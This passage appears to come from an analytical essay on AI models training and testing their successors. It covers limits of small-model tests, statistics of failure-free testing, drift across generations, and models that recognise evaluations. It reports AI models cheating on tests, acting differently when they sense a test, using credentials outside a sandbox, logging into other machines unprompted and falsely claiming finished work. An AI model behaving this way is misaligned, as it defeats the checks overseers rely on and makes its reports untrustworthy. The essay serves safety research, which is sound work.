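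The results give some support to testing on small models, because the choice of data explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. But the system also did better than language models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data. Hunter and colleagues had found that fine-tuning other models was the best predictor of spillover, but they compared the sizes of changes, while this study looked only at whether a change would pass a threshold.

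Emergent misalignment from insecure code is the clearest case where results from small models are a poor guide to large ones. The two open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen model, both have more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between a model's size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. Training models a tenth as large on the same data would have shown a weak or inconsistent effect, or none. They also cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger ones were if anything less affected, although the trend was not statistically significant. Extending that trend to a large successor would have wrongly predicted a weaker effect.

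The size difference here is also far greater than the one Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more than 300 times the size of a 2-billion-parameter candidate, while their test covered a 4.7-fold difference. Chen's team also studied a different question, whether a repair that works on a small model works on a larger one, while Schreiber and Goldstein's results concern harm that the small model may never show. If a candidate misbehaves, the author has good reason to change the data, but a candidate's good behavior is much weaker evidence that a large successor will behave well, particularly if the fault requires abilities that the candidate lacks.

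The successor may also be trained further after the author tests it. de la Fuente and Conmy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Claude-written responses expressing a philosophy of impermanence, to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. Further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. The effect lasted better when they mixed the Qwen model's own ordinary answers into the training from the start. Adding those answers only afterwards restored the lost ability but weakened the good behaviour. An author that tests its candidates straight after fine-tuning could therefore choose data whose effect disappears before anyone uses the successor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

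## What experiments on candidates cannot show

Even if nobody trains the successor further after its tests, it will meet situations that the tests did not include. An author could have staged many of them by translating its questions into other languages, moving them to unfamiliar subjects, letting a conversation run for hundreds of turns, or having a user insist on a wrong answer. Other situations are much harder to stage because they involve abilities that no candidate had, real power, or something that nobody imagined.

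### Situations that a test can't stage

Suppose the author has taught its candidates to speak plainly when the evidence is settled and to hedge when it is mixed, and they do both well. A later, more capable successor reads the same mixed studies of a diet and works out which ones are flawed. The question is now settled for this successor, so it should answer plainly. It may hedge anyway, because every question of this kind in its training called for hedging. The author couldn't have tested for this, since it believed the evidence was mixed and would have marked the plain answer wrong.

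Developers can't easily test what a candidate would do with real power. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises the worry with the example of an AI that could replace people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. Training never offered that option, so no reward could have discouraged it, and no developer would offer it in a test. Developers can build a pretend version, in which the candidate seems to control a company or an army, but a capable candidate may notice the pretence. Smaller kinds of power raise the same problem. A blunt answer about a drug has no consequences in a test, but in use it might lead a health agency to withdraw the drug, and a successor that knew this might start to hedge.

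Some failures are not foreseen until a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group inside the company access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before its release had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring. When it replayed some of the situations, the monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those the monitoring missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines without a good reason.

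A limited release is itself an experiment, and it works for failures that people can notice and undo. For example, developers could catch a hedging habit by reading a sample of real conversations. A limited release is much less useful against a failure that does most of its damage the first time it happens.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an author picks 3,000 settled questions at random from those that users will ask, and the candidate answers all of them plainly. If it hedged needlessly at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent tests would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

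p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The author can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That may be good enough for hedging but would not be for sabotage, because a successor that handles a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. In 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Because the suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, the company expected that the model recognised the other variants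 as tests too, and doubted that the results represented real situations. Similar variants also provide weaker statistical evidence than independent tests. If all the variants of a scenario always produced the same result, 3,000 variants of the three scenarios would amount to three tests, and three tests without a failure only put the failure rate below 63%.

The limit applies only to situations like those tested. Suppose that 1% of the requests the successor receives are of kinds that the tests left out. Its overall failure rate is then

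0.99 × (rate on tested kinds) + 0.01 × (rate on untested kinds)

If the successor's failure rate on the tested kinds is at its limit of 0.1% and it always fails on the untested kinds, its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the limit. More tests of the old kinds would reduce only the part of the overall rate that comes from those kinds.

### When the candidate recognises the test

A test is also less informative if the candidate knows it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Reports from 2026 suggest that this is now common, although the behaviour doesn't always change in the expected direction.

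Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real cases, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Depending on the model, the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. They did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use.

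Success rates differed greatly depending on what a model thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matching of tests to real cases is approximate and that six models is a small sample.

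In other cases, a test has made a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, forum user peralice (2026) put two Claude models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

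According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent being tested, and the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse. Other tests showed little change. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect people in real use.

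These effects make a good test result hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. The improvement could come from better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

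Recognizing the test probably doesn't explain all of the difference between models. Anthropic also audited its models with tools that read their internal activity, and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were about equally aware by this measure, yet Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The comparison is rough because the audit and the sandbox scenarios are different tests. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

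Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Models may also notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

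An author could try to allow for this in its statistics. Suppose its candidate recognises 83.7% of the 3,000 tests, the top of OpenAI's range, and would behave well in those whatever its values. Only about 490 tests are then informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The author would also have to know which tests the candidate recognised, and a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this.

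An AI that writes its successor's tests may make them easier for the successor to recognise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also note that models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues. A successor that has learned from thousands of examples written by the same AI should be especially good at recognising that AI's style.

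Realistic materials help, but OpenAI warns that a model may recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. It also says an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An AI testing its successors would therefore have to keep rebuilding its tests as they improved.

### Errors that surface only after deployment

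Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that an automated safety programme can go wrong even if every AI in it is honest. They picture many copies of Agent N working with people on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

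The argument assumes that the first agent is not scheming, and it sets aside cases in which the researchers know they have failed to find a solution. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a wrong result that everyone finds convincing.

Researchers can't measure alignment directly, because nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests, signals inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models with deliberately planted faults. Someone must then judge how much these substitutes reveal about the AI itself. Experts can disagree about this, and human reviewers may be systematically wrong.

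The other source is combining the evidence. Suppose ten studies each conclude that Agent N+1 is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%. Studies by copies of one agent are likely to share such assumptions, because the copies have the same weights, training data and reward signals. Bowkis and colleagues note that some of these connections will be unknown, and that studies can be dependent as a group even if every pair of them is independent.

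Human research also contains errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI agents to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval discourages the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make kinds of mistake that people don't look for, and they produce so much work that reviewers may hurry. Current models already make plenty of errors on hard tasks. The paper cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but the same behaviour would be harder to catch in a judgement about whether an experiment measures honesty.

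In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because they may not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until a misaligned AI has been deployed.

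That doesn't rule out learning from smaller mistakes. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The incidents were not catastrophic, so the company could revise its view. An author whose faults show up as small, visible incidents could learn from them in a similar way. The argument is strongest for faults that stay hidden until the successor has enough power to do great damage.

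Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, and they don't estimate how much worse automated research would be. They propose testing this, for example by giving agents the records of finished research projects to continue and comparing their results with people's. One of their two possible remedies is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and trust that the skill carries over to tasks people can't grade. But developers would then have to predict how the author generalizes, just as the author has to predict how its successor will. The other remedy is to divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check, but existing methods have no good way to combine the parts if their errors are correlated.

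### A fault that author and successor share

Connected errors are an especially serious problem when an author checks its own successor. An author that hedges by habit will see nothing wrong with a successor's hedging. Ten copies of the author will probably agree, and so will the successor if asked to review its own answers. These extra reviews add very little to the first one.

The shared habit could also affect which tests the author thinks of. An author that regards qualifications as ordinary politeness has no reason to count them.

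Reviewers who differ from the author would help, but they aren't fully independent either. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average behaviour of other companies' models best predicted what a given model would do, so a panel of models from several companies could miss a fault common to most language models. Human reviewers share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Counting the qualifications would expose the habit even if every reviewer liked the answers, provided someone thought to do it.

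A model that resembles its successor might be better at predicting what the successor will learn, so developers may still want a closely related model to write the training data. They could have people and an unrelated model write and grade the tests. The related model could see the results and revise its data, but it would not decide whether the successor had passed.

### Small steps and small losses

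An AI might reduce the risk by making each successor only slightly more capable than itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues for this approach. People would need to build one AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that take a human expert about a year. That AI would train a successor for two-year projects, which would train another for still harder ones, and so on into other fields. No AI would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

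The essay considers the objection that this merely divides one enormous distribution shift into many small ones. It replies that the labour available for checking grows along with the abilities that need checking, so the gap never becomes large. It calls the result a "basin of instruction following", in which a partly aligned AI produces a better aligned one. This hope is much like the case for self-knowledge, except that here the AI only needs to be good enough to improve on itself.

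A commenter on the essay doubted that one step prepares an AI for the next. An AI that has learned to stop chatbots from offending people may be poorly prepared to judge whether another model's new medicines are harmful. The commenter compared alignment with computer security, where programmers keep fixing holes but also keep adding features that create new ones. If alignment consists of handling thousands of cases well, each new ability brings cases that no earlier author has faced. If it has a simple core, such as caring about what is true, that core might survive many steps. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, though the experiments in which spillover followed unexpected paths give some reason to doubt that alignment has a simple core.

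The same commenter pointed out that each step would lose something. Suppose alignment survives each step with a probability of 99%, the losses are independent, and nobody ever corrects them. After 20 steps, the probability that it has survived is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

At 98% per step, the commenter's illustrative figure, it is about 67%. At 99% over 100 steps, it is about 37%.

Smaller steps do not automatically improve these odds, because it takes more of them to reach the same level of ability. If steps half as large each lose half as much, the chain needs 40 steps at 99.5%, which again gives 82%. If they each lose only a quarter as much, the result is 0.9975⁴⁰, or about 90%. Smaller steps therefore help only if the loss shrinks faster than the step. That is plausible if most losses happen when a successor encounters something quite unlike its training, but much less so if every new round of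 training adds a little error, however similar the models are.

The assumption of independence also matters, and its effect depends on the kind of loss. If every author uses the same recipe and the only danger is a 1% chance that the recipe is flawed, a chain of any length has a 99% chance of surviving. Gradual drift behaves differently. Suppose each successor hedges on one percentage point more or fewer of the settled questions than its author. If the direction is random each time, the changes partly cancel out, and after 20 steps the chain will typically be about 4.5 points from where it started. If the direction is always the same, it will be 20 points away. Authors and successors with the same inductive biases would probably tend to drift in the same direction.

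### Whether a successor would correct the losses

Even a modest amount of correction changes these results a great deal. Let d be the drift that a model inherits, in percentage points, and suppose each generation removes a share c of it and adds one new point:

d_next = (1 − c) · d + 1

With no correction, the drift after 20 generations is 20 points. If each generation removes a fifth of what it inherits, the drift levels off at 5 points, no matter how long the chain is. But if each generation exaggerates what it inherits by a tenth (c = −0.1), the drift reaches about 57 points after 20 generations. Exaggeration is plausible when an author that favors qualifications grades the answers, since it may choose the candidate that adds the most qualifications.

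A successor would correct a loss only if it saw one. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, an essay on an AI safety forum, sets out when an almost aligned AI would move closer to full alignment. The AI would have to be willing to change its own goals, care about what people want from the change, and be capable enough for its changes to bring it closer on balance. The first condition is a problem because an AI that judges its present goals only by those same goals will always keep them, along with any errors they contain. Yudkowsky and Soares predict much the same for an AI that fixes its own flaws.

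The essay proposes a way out. A made thing gets its purpose from its maker, whereas a living thing gets its purpose from evolution. An AI that accepts this should judge itself by what its designers intended, or would have intended if they had made no mistakes. An AI built by another AI would trace its purpose back through the chain to the people who started it. A successor that reasoned this way would treat the values of the model that built it as evidence of what people wanted, and could correct an error that every earlier model had passed on.

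An AI can understand its maker's intention without adopting it. The writer accepts that the process works only if the AI already cares about what people want, and warns that a model trained on human writing may reason about itself as if it were human and had its own interests. A chain of successors with slightly wrong goals could lose the concern for what people want along with everything else. An author that wanted its successors to correct its errors would have to pass on the willingness to accept correction more faithfully than any other value, and that willingness could also generalize wrongly. For example, a successor might learn to accept corrections from its author but not from people, because nearly all the corrections in its training came from its author.

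Developers can make correction depend less on the successor's motives by comparing each model with something fixed, such as the original written principles or a stored copy of the first model and a set of its answers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic makes its case about each new model's alignment risk by comparing it with the last one's. thezvi likes the format but fears that the company will dismiss each small change and keep repeating its earlier arguments after they have stopped being credible. A test that can detect only changes of about 11 points, like the ability checks in the study of automated researchers, would miss every one of 20 one-point changes between neighbouring generations, but it would catch the 20-point total if developers also ran it against the first model.
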